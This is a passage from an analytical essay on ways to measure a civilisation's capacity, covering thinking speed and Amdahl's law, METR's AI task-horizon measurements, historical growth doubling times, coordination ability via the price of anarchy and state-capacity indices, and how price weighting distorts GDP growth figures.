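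The economist Robin Hanson describes what a society of such emulations might be like in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects a typical one to run about a thousand times faster than a human, with running costs roughly proportional to speed. One emulation at a thousand times human speed would then cost about as much as a thousand at human speed, and both would do the same total amount of thinking, so counting operations wouldn't distinguish them. But the fast emulation would finish a four-year course in about a day and a half, while a thousand ordinary students would still need four years.

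Nobody has emulated a human brain, so these are thought experiments about speed. Real inventions have produced equally large speed-ups in narrower fields. A message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by steamship, but only minutes by the telegraph cable of 1866. Measured by speed, the telegraph easily counts as transformative, although it used very little energy and freed few hours of labour.

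A very fast mind would find the rest of the world slow. Light takes about 37 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back. That would feel like about ten hours to an emulation running a million times faster than a human, so it might prefer to work with colleagues in the same building.

### What speed leaves unchanged

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can use them. The rule that now bears his name applies to any process with a fixed set of steps:

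overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the steps that get faster, and *s* is how many times faster they get. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 for thinking and 10 for an experiment. If the researchers think 1,000 times faster, the 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the experiment still takes 10 days. The whole project then takes 10.09 days, which is 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 10 times faster.

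| Share of the time that speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | That share runs 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

Many things a civilisation wants involve long waits. Doctors who want to know how patients fare five years after a treatment have to wait five years. Concrete usually takes about four weeks to reach its intended strength. People who have to agree to a project need time to read the plans and argue about them. If a bridge takes one year to design, three to get approved and four to build, a designer who works 1,000 times faster cuts the total from eight years to seven.

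Amdahl's law applies to a fixed set of steps, but a fast thinker might change the steps. It could run ten experiments at once, or replace some with simulations. In the research example, halving the experiment's length would at first have saved only 5 days out of 100. Once the thinking takes two hours, the same improvement halves the length of the whole project, so people have far more reason to look for it. The law therefore gives a limit on how much a given procedure can speed up, but it can't be used to forecast how fast research as a whole could go.

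Some waits are harder to eliminate. A simulation can replace a clinical trial only if somebody already understands the body well enough to trust the simulation. Consent is a special case, because a government that skips public consultation finishes a bridge sooner but doesn't obtain consent any faster.

### The length of a task

Time can also measure how hard a task is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes their *task horizons*. A system's horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with about 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a program, take a person a few seconds. Another, writing a script that converts data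 from one format to another, takes 56 minutes.

METR first times how long professionals, with about five years' experience on average, take to do each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 of the tasks. On the two sets that contain the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so a 50% success rate for a machine is better than it sounds.

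Next, AI agents attempt each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a slightly rearranged form, the curve is

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are four to one.

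For example, Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's model o3 has a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. They also found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter, which would give o3 an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes. That ratio corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With the same curve, o3 would succeed at 22% of eight-hour tasks and have a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

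The horizon is an average over tasks that vary a lot. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

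*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gives a figure for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The latest figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

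| Model | Year | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | roughly 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had before the November update. Estimating the task length at which an agent fails half the time requires many tasks that the agent fails. The set METR adopted in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the data gave little indication of the limit of its abilities, and a few more successes or failures would have changed the estimate greatly. The update adds much longer tasks, though Newsroom America's *METR's Updated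 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates.

On this measure, AI is changing fast enough to count as transformative. From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. Faisal puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months. If that pace continued, after about 25 months horizons would be ten times as long as under the older trend.

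### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's tasks are easier to check than most work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores every task, that agents never have to deal with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. He also considers the sample of people too small and unrepresentative. Kwa and colleagues had already reported several of these limits. They found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

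The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. When METR timed contractors on problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that METR counts as two hours long might therefore take somebody who knows the project between 7 and 24 minutes. Tools matter too. If new ones let programmers finish every task in a quarter of the time, METR would have to time the tasks again, and the same AI system's horizon would fall to a quarter of its former length.

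OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Putting the middle of each range into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, because it fits a curve to only two ranges of task length, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than either. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google.

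Naam concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. That seems right about reliable work but less so about the direction of change, since agents at OpenAI took only seven months to double their success on the shorter tasks. They got better at sometimes completing hard tasks, but not much better at completing moderate ones nearly every time. The 50% horizon is more useful to someone who can easily check the results, while even an 80% success rate may be too low for someone who can't.

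Judgment is even harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than models from a year earlier.

### Why a long horizon says little about a civilisation

Groups have always completed tasks far longer than any member could manage alone. A cathedral took millions of hours of labour, but most masons only needed to be able to finish their own part. METR deliberately leaves out work that splits this easily, and would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Writing a week's worth of software is a striking new ability for a machine, but a civilisation with programmers could already get that software written.

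The change for the civilisation is in how many such tasks it can get done, how soon and at what price. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to measure the price. METR compared people and AI agents at speeding up the training of a small language model. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The budget above which people became the better buy ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the six models METR tested. These figures are very uncertain, but they show that an agent can be capable of a kind of work and still be a poor choice for a large project.

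Amdahl's law also applies here, because the tasks an agent takes over may not be the ones that limit overall speed. In November METR published a study of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The estimate was about a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). Naam cites two economists who find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the increase.

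Even if AI caused all of the doubling in speed, the room left for further gains could vary widely. AI might have made half of the work almost instantaneous and left the other half untouched, in which case faster AI would gain nothing more. Or it might have made 90% of the work 2.25 times faster, which also doubles the overall speed but leaves room for a further fivefold gain. We would need to know which steps are still slow to tell these cases apart, and TheZvi notes that Anthropic had this part of the analysis removed before publication.

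### How long output takes to double

The usual time-based measure for a whole civilisation is how long its output takes to double. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted a series for world output over two million years with three periods of steady growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Output multiplied by a few hundred in each period, and grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives Hanson's estimated doubling times as 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

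On this measure, farming and industry are transformative and almost nothing else in history is. Printing and electricity would count only as parts of a longer run of growth. Hanson also tentatively forecasts from the pattern that the industrial period of growth may end fairly soon, since multiplying output by a few hundred takes about eight doublings. On the same figures, another jump of similar size would bring a doubling time of nine to 16 days.

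The 6.3-year doubling time is somewhat suspect because it implies growth of 11.6% a year, far more than the world economy has ever sustained. Hanson explains this by treating today's economy as a mixture in which industry hasn't fully taken over from farming. But two years earlier, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had put the current doubling time at 15 years and the next one at between one month and four years. His forecast depends heavily on how he fits the curve, since it can move from years to days.

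The data are also thin. Hanson started from a series by the economist Brad De Long, who combined modern output figures with older estimates of population. Hanson then adjusted the series for newer estimates of prehistoric population, so for most of the two million years it mainly reflects guesses about population size. Several exponential curves can fit almost any series that speeds up, whether or not it has real breaks, and three periods provide only two jumps from which to predict a third.

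Other people divide the past differently. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots the world economy's doubling time against its size and finds the industrial revolution almost exactly on trend, as if growth had simply sped up as the economy got bigger. AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) finds that growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

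Philippon's work also raises a doubt about doubling times. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity tends to rise by similar amounts each year, not by similar percentages. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it takes 50 years to reach 200 and another 100 years to reach 400. The longer doubling time looks like a slowdown, even though the yearly gain is constant. Total output can still grow exponentially if population and capital do. But if productivity growth is additive, a working test that extends an exponential trend in productivity would set its threshold too high, and the error would grow with the length of the test's period.

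## Can the ability to coordinate be measured?

Energy, operations and hours can all be added up across people, but a group can have plenty of each and still be unable to act together. Suppose two planets have the same power stations and the same computers. Each has two hostile blocs that spend a tenth of their output on weapons, and each bloc would disarm if it could be sure the other would too. On the first planet, the blocs can sign a treaty and check that both sides keep it. On the second they can't, so both stay armed. The first planet can do everything the second can, since its blocs remain free to arm, and it can also disarm. Its larger option set gives it more capacity, even though both planets have the same energy and computing power.

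People on both planets want the same things. Everyone on the second planet would prefer disarmament to an arms race, but each bloc controls only its own weapons. *Coordination ability* is the extent to which a group can achieve outcomes that its members could reach together but not separately. Groups need it to stop a war, keep a treaty or build a sea wall, which protects people whether or not they helped pay for it.

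### What separate choices cost

Game theorists have a formal measure of what a group loses when its members act separately. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed it in 1999, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), and Papadimitriou named it the *price of anarchy* in 2001:

price of anarchy = total cost of the worst equilibrium ÷ total cost of the best plan

An equilibrium is a situation in which no member can do better by changing only his or her own choice.

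The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everybody takes it, *x* rises to 1, and every trip takes an hour.

A planner could do better by sending some drivers down the wide road. The average journey would then take

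*x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 = 1 − *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>

hours. This is lowest when *x* is 1/2, where it comes to 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Nobody loses under the plan, because drivers on the wide road take an hour, as before, and the others take half an hour. But any driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching, so the plan collapses unless something holds it in place.

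In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow everyone down. Suppose a northern and a southern route each have one stretch that always takes an hour and one that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it. Half the drivers take each route, and every journey takes an hour and a half. The city then opens a link that takes no time to cross and lets drivers combine the two *x*-hour stretches. Neither stretch can take more than an hour, so everyone uses both, and every journey now takes two hours. A single agent can't lose from an extra option in this way because it can leave the option unused, but a group can if its members have no way to agree to leave the link empty.

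Both examples have a price of anarchy of 4/3, and *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites a proof that no road network can exceed this if delays rise linearly with traffic. It also cites an estimated upper limit of between 1.11 and 1.22 for the real price in Singapore. When delays rise more steeply, the price has no upper limit. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) shows this by changing the narrow road's time from *x* to *x*<sup>*d*</sup> hours. Drivers who choose separately still take an hour each, but as *d* grows, the best plan's average time shrinks towards zero, because diverting a few drivers makes the narrow road much faster for the rest.

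The amount of traffic matters too. In the table, *x* is the number of drivers on the narrow road as a share of the original traffic.

| Version of Pigou's roads | Average time, separate choices | Average time, best plan | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original traffic | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 |
| Original traffic | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| Twice the original traffic | 60 minutes | 52.5 minutes | 1.14 |
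| Original traffic, narrow road takes *x*<sup>10</sup> hours | 60 minutes | 17 minutes | 3.5 |

### The share of the gap that a group closes

The price of anarchy describes a situation, not a group. It gives the size of the loss from acting separately, but two towns with the same roads have the same price even if one of them has learned to manage its traffic. A simple extension, which is a construction for present purposes and not a standard measure, is to ask how much of the loss a group avoids:

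coordination ability = (cost of separate choices − cost the group can reach) ÷ (cost of separate choices − cost of the best plan)

A group that can do no better than if its members chose separately scores 0, and one that can carry out the best plan scores 1. If a town can persuade a fifth of its drivers to take the wide road, the average journey falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.84 hours. This saves 0.16 of a possible 0.25 hours, so the town scores 0.64. The first volunteers help the most, since the first tenth of the drivers raises the score by 0.36 and the second tenth by 0.28.

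A toll can close the whole gap. If drivers value the toll on the narrow road at half an hour of their time, they will split evenly between the roads, and the town can give the money back. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) studies a cruder tool, adding deliberate delays that count as part of the travel time. This also closes the whole gap on Pigou's roads. A barrier could make the narrow road slower than the wide one once half the drivers were on it, so nobody would have a reason to trigger the delay. For two-road networks in general, though, the best such rules only guarantee a price of anarchy of about 1.19, down from 4/3.

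The score depends on both the group and the game. A town that scores 1 on its roads, where everyone can see a barrier, may score 0 on a shared fishery, where nobody can see what the other boats catch at night. Another town might do the reverse. Ranking the two towns overall requires deciding how much traffic matters compared with fish. At half the original traffic there is no gap to close, so the score is undefined. The "best plan" also depends on whose interests count and whether a planner cares about the average driver or the slowest.

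In games with several equilibria, a group can score well by luck rather than skill. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, as long as everyone uses the same side, so a group that happened to start on the left would score well without having agreed on anything. A fair test would put the group through many games, including new ones. Nobody has done this for a civilisation, so researchers rely on indirect measures.

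### Big cities and strong states

The oldest stand-in for the ability to coordinate is the size of a society's largest settlement. *The Computational Power of a Human Society* (Wolpert and Harper, 2025) lists anthropologists who have used it since the 1950s. The reasoning is that a big city has to bring in food from far away, remove waste and keep the peace among strangers. Historians can also estimate a city's size from its walls, houses and grain supply, even when no laws or treaties survive. Morris's index of social development scores organisation this way, using populations of about a million for Rome in 1 CE and 26.7 million for Tokyo in 2000.

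By this measure, Western Europe lost most of its ability to coordinate when Rome shrank and didn't regain it until London reached a million people around 1800. That is plausible for the centuries right after Rome, but less so for the 18th century, when states and trading companies operated across oceans. City size also depends on transport, medicine and energy. The measure is plainly wrong for some countries today. Kinshasa has more than 15 million people and Zurich fewer than half a million, but few people would say that the Democratic Republic of the Congo coordinates better than Switzerland.

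Political scientists look at governments instead. Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, define *state capacity* as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state, which are defence, internal order, basic infrastructure and raising revenue. They combine 21 indicators of a state's powers to tax, to coerce and to administer, such as tax revenue as a share of output, police officers per thousand people and how often the state holds a census. Their model treats each indicator as a noisy sign of one hidden quantity:

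indicator = constant + weight × state capacity + error

The weights and the hidden scores are estimated together from 94,135 data points. This produces yearly scores from 1960 to 2015, which range from about −2.3 to 3 and cover up to 163 countries in any one year.

Hanson and Sigman left out school enrolment and infant mortality to separate capacity from results. A state may be able to improve these outcomes but choose not to. Taxes raise the same difficulty, because a strong state may prefer to keep them low.

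They also tried to estimate two or three separate kinds of capacity, but only the model with one kind gave stable results. They take this as a sign that the kinds support one another, as when taxes pay for police and police help enforce taxes. It could also mean that 21 patchy indicators hold too little information to separate them.

*Measures of state capacity* compares seven common indices and finds that they agree closely overall, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.94, but disagree strongly about some countries. As a result, replacing one index with another can lead to completely different statistical conclusions. The Hanson–Sigman scores also have no natural zero, so a working test that requires a tenfold rise makes no sense on them. The version published in Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) ends in 2015.

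More fundamentally, state capacity covers only one way to coordinate. Hanson and Sigman describe it as the state's power to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. That includes a government that makes drivers take the wide road, but not neighbours who agree to take turns. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes Törbel, a Swiss village with a rule from 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. The villagers could check this by counting cows, which took very little government. National scores also can't show whether states can coordinate with each other. A world of 200 highly capable states, all very good at fighting wars, might still be very bad at ending them.

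### Are some small groups better at everything?

Psychologists, unlike historians, can test the same group on many tasks. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming to 40 groups of three people, and then to 152 groups of two to five. They wanted to know whether groups that did well on one task also did well on the others. If so, a single hidden score, which they called *c*, could partly predict a group's performance on every task, much as general intelligence does for individuals.

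The first factor accounted for 43% of the differences in performance. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* notes that the usual figure for individual intelligence tests is 30% to 50%. But even if five tasks were unrelated, the first factor would have to account for at least 20%. If every pair of five tasks had the same correlation, 43% would imply a correlation of about 0.29, so a group's score on one task would only weakly predict its score on another.

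Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and concluded that the data did not show a general factor with a substantial influence across a wide range of tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* and reported strong support for the factor. How a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skill did.

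Woolley co-wrote that analysis, which matters because *g versus c*, a review of 19 samples, found that every attempt by her and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The review also found that a group's performance on a further task had a correlation of 0.26 with *c* and only 0.06 with its members' average IQ. But all except one of the studies behind the 0.26 came from Woolley and her collaborators, and a correlation of that size explains only about 7% of the differences in performance between groups. Older research cited in the review had found a correlation of 0.28 for average IQ.

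Researchers who accept the factor are still revising it. In the preprint *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) find that a model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, and a general factor above them fits the data from 22 studies better than the other models they tried.

Some groups probably are better than others across a range of tasks, but *c* is too uncertain to use as a measure of capacity until independent teams can reproduce it reliably. It would also be a poor guide to treaties, because the groups studied had two to six members who could talk freely, worked together for a few hours and mostly wanted the same thing. On Pigou's roads, everybody already knows the best plan, and the hard part is getting drivers to keep to it.

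### A society as a computer

Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, and Harper, a historian, propose a measure that could cover whole societies. They argue that a society takes in information about its surroundings, processes it and acts on the result, so it is literally a computer. They build it from *machines*, which might be people, firms, cities or, in their main example, occupations. The machines work in steps:

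1. Each machine receives the same kinds of input, namely an observation of the environment and messages from some of the other machines.
2. It combines these with its own current state, using a fixed rule, to produce a new state and a message.
3. It sends the message to the machines that listen to it.
4. After a set number of steps, the society acts on its environment, observes it again and starts over.

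A hunting band is a simple case, in which the hunters are the machines, their calls are the messages, and sunset limits the number of steps. Suppose ten hunters stand in a line and each can speak only to the next. News of a deer takes nine steps to get from the first hunter to the last. If everyone can hear the first hunter, it takes one. With only five steps before dark, the band that hears the news all at once can surround the deer and the other can't, although both have the same people, food and total brainpower. A count of operations would miss this kind of capacity. Wolpert and Harper therefore judge a society by how well it responds in a fixed time.

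The model also represents the environment as a set of machines, such as weather, plagues and crops. A society that computes well can extract more energy from its environment and use it to compute more. The model defines this loop precisely but doesn't yet give a number for any real society.

Wolpert and Harper suggest counting occupations as a proxy, since a society's jobs reflect what it knows how to do. By their estimate, a city of a million people in today's American urban network would have about 400 occupations, while surviving inscriptions and texts record fewer than half as many for ancient Rome. Some of that gap may come from Roman jobs that don't appear in the surviving sources. The count also depends on the list, since the United Nations recognises 436 occupations at its most detailed level and the European Union 3,008. Wolpert and Harper reply that the number of occupations appears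 to grow with city size in the same way at every level of detail. That supports comparisons between cities on one list, but comparing Rome with New York still requires a list that fits both.

They haven't yet built the long historical dataset they need, and they present their curves for past societies as a hypothesis. The Seshat databank already scores past societies on size and hierarchy, but they want to measure the computation itself. They admit that a count treats a beet farmer and a nuclear physicist alike, and that two societies with identical occupations could differ in how those occupations interact. The second problem is more serious here, because coordination consists of those interactions. A high count is still indirect evidence of coordination, since specialists can't survive unless others reliably feed them.

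The model also leaves out conflict. Wolpert and Harper classify it as a kind of team game, in which all the parts serve one goal. It can't represent a hunter who keeps quiet about a deer so that he can have it to himself. A measure built on the model might capture how fast a society can work out a good plan, but not whether its members will stick to it.

### One agency at the top

A civilisation at the upper end of coordination ability could solve any coordination problem among its members. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control major matters such as taxes and territory. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a very powerful machine could each qualify. So could a moral code that everybody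 followed because its followers favoured one another. A singleton could leave most decisions to its members, as a liberal state does. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth.

According to Bostrom, these arrangements can all solve global coordination problems. A singleton could stop arms races and prevent a race to settle space in which rivals used up resources just to arrive first. It wouldn't necessarily score 1 on every game because, as Bostrom grants, extra layers of bureaucracy could waste some of the gains.

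Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that humanity or its successors will eventually form a singleton. He points to a trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The trend holds over thousands of years but has not been steady. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom expects better surveillance and communication to make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography to make some kinds harder.

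Many people would hesitate to put this at the top of a scale, because coordination can also do harm, as when firms fix prices or a dictatorship's police forces work together. A united world could also make the same mistake everywhere at once, a danger Bostrom himself raises. A badly run state today may lose people to its neighbours, copy their inventions, or fall behind and reform, but a badly run singleton would have no neighbours. The geographer Jared Diamond makes a similar argument about the 15th century in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). China's court could end the country's great ocean voyages on its own, whereas Columbus could ask Spain after Portugal turned him down.

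The usual reply is that every capacity, including energy, can be misused. This works for price-fixing as long as we say whose ability we are measuring. A cartel makes sellers better able to coordinate, and their customers pay higher prices. Oppression similarly lets the state do more while most of its subjects can do less.

Shared error is harder to dismiss, because it can reduce capacity itself. The ability to coordinate adds to a group's capacity only while the group can still choose not to use it. A group that can coordinate can let its members try different things, and Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might do this. But he also thinks a singleton might be able to make itself permanent. If it used that power to suppress every alternative, it would give up options that a divided world still had.

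### Inventions that help people to act together

Several inventions, including writing, stand out on this measure but hardly show up in energy use. Most of the earliest known tablets, from the city of Uruk in the late fourth millennium BCE, are accounts of goods such as grain, beer and livestock. A written record of a debt lasts longer than anyone's memory of it, and an official who has never met the debtor can read it.

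Law changes what people gain by acting alone. A fine for taking the narrow road works like the toll if drivers expect to pay it.

Money can help a group coordinate even when nobody is tempted to cheat. Suppose a baker wants fish, a fisher wants cloth and a weaver wants bread. No two of them can make a swap that suits both, so if they only barter in pairs, nobody trades. With one coin, the baker can buy the fish, the fisher the cloth and the weaver the bread, which returns the coin to the baker. The group's score rises from 0 to 1 with no more food, cloth or energy than before. AI systems that negotiate for people might one day arrange such three-way trades without a coin.

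Verification matters most for agreements that no court can enforce. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. This left their Kardashev rating unchanged and reduced their count of weapons, but the two states could now do something together that neither would have risked alone. The United States left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. The inspectors' methods still worked, so a civilisation can lose some of its ability to coordinate without losing any technology.

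## Can economic output stand in for capacity?

An economy's output depends on its energy, machines, working hours and people's ability to cooperate, so output seems to combine in one number what the other measures count separately. *Gross world product* (GWP), the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year, uses prices to add up things with no common physical unit. If a loaf costs £2 and a haircut costs £20, the haircut counts as ten loaves. This rate isn't arbitrary, because anyone who pays for the haircut could have bought ten loaves instead.

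Output also has a long record. The De Long series behind Hanson's growth modes goes back to prehistory. Its early figures are weak evidence, but they are on the same scale as today's, so people can compare the effects of farming with those of electricity.

Output measures what people produce with their capacity, so it can fall even when they could still do as much as before. If a country's workers all chose a four-day week, output would probably fall, but they could go back to five days whenever they liked. Official figures also leave out most unpaid work. Trammell (2026) points out in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that cooking a meal counts if a restaurant does it but not if a family does it at home.

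### Definitions based on growth

Growth rates can put a number on phrases like "comparable to the industrial revolution". In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) quotes Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, who defines AI as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people used it wherever it was profitable. If the economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year, the threshold is 30%. Output would then double every 2.6 years instead of every 23, and after about ten years it would be ten times what it would have been at 3% growth.

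Because of the assumption about profitable use, software that governments banned could still qualify, as it could under Karnofsky's long definition. But nobody could tell from the growth figures alone whether such software qualified.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, uses output to describe how suddenly AI transforms the world, a process forecasters call *takeoff*. In a slow takeoff, gross world product doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling starts. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. The test therefore distinguishes a world that first has a few years of very fast growth from one that jumps straight to even faster growth.

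In a 2025 research agenda, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal use productivity instead of total output, defining transformative AI by a sustained rise in productivity growth to several times its historical average. This can conflict with Cotra's definition. Suppose robots do all the work, each robot can build one more robot a year, and their owners devote 30% of output to building robots. The number of robots and total output then both grow by 30% a year. That would meet Cotra's threshold, but if robots count as capital, productivity isn't growing at all, because each robot produces the same amount as before.

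### Old prices or new prices?

Economists measure growth in *real* output, which is supposed to reflect changes in quantities and not in prices. But they still need prices to weigh one quantity against another, and technology changes those prices.

Suppose people spend $5 on computing and $95 on everything else. The output of computing then rises 1,000-fold and its price falls 1,000-fold, while nothing else changes. At the old prices, total output rises from $100 to $95 + $5 × 1,000 = $5,095, a 51-fold increase. At the new prices, the original computing was worth only half a cent, so total output rises from $95.005 to $100, or about 5%.

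Another method updates the weights continuously:

growth in output = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (share of spending on good *i*) × (growth in quantity of good *i*)

In this example, the quantity of computing rises exactly as fast as its price falls, so computing stays at 5% of spending. Output then rises by a factor of 1,000<sup>0.05</sup> = 1.41.

| Weights | Rise in total output | Passes a test with a factor of ten? |
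|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 51-fold | Yes |
| New prices | 5% | No |
| Continuously updated shares | 41% | No |

In 1996, American statisticians switched from fixed prices to *chaining*, which is close to the third method. A comment on *What do GDP growth curves really mean?* quotes their reasons. Growth estimates had depended heavily on the choice of base year, and a very steep fall in computer prices had made the problem urgent. The statisticians now compare each period with the next using both periods' prices, then take the geometric mean of the two results.

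Chaining works best when change is gradual. Yearly chaining would give a rise of 45% if the computing boom were spread evenly over ten years, which is close to the continuous figure, but a 7.3-fold rise if the whole boom happened between two yearly counts, even with the same final prices and quantities. The same technology would therefore seem far more important if it arrived suddenly.

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, asks why official American output has risen only sixfold since 1960. He guesses that his laptop, smartphone or internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average person's yearly income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. To explain this, he describes an economy that produces equal amounts of apples and brass at equal prices. Brass output then rises fivefold and its price falls to a tenth, while the output and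 price of apples stay the same. Total output triples at the old prices but rises by only 36% at the new ones. A calculation at recent prices therefore gives little weight to goods that have become cheap, even in the years when they were expensive.

Wentworth concludes that real output mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. Steady growth in output is therefore poor evidence that technology improves steadily. He expects real output to look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because goods that remain scarce, such as paintings by the old masters, would dominate the total.

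His argument is strongest against measuring output at fixed recent prices. He acknowledges that American statisticians use chaining but thinks the lesson for long periods is much the same. One commenter replies that low weights for cheap goods are often correct, since a price reflects what one more unit is worth to the buyer. If people always want to spend 5% of their money on computing, they would value the 1,000-fold increase in computing exactly as much as 41% more of everything, so 41% correctly measures how much better off they are.

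It is the wrong measure of how much they can compute. A weather forecaster in this economy can run 1,000 times as many calculations, whatever they are worth to the average consumer. The old-price figure of 51 measures neither quantity, although Wentworth defends old prices as a guide to how strange the present would look to people in the past. Trammell's counterexample is an ocean that turns into orange juice. This would multiply output enormously at today's prices, but the main result would be free orange juice for people at the beach.

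### The price of light

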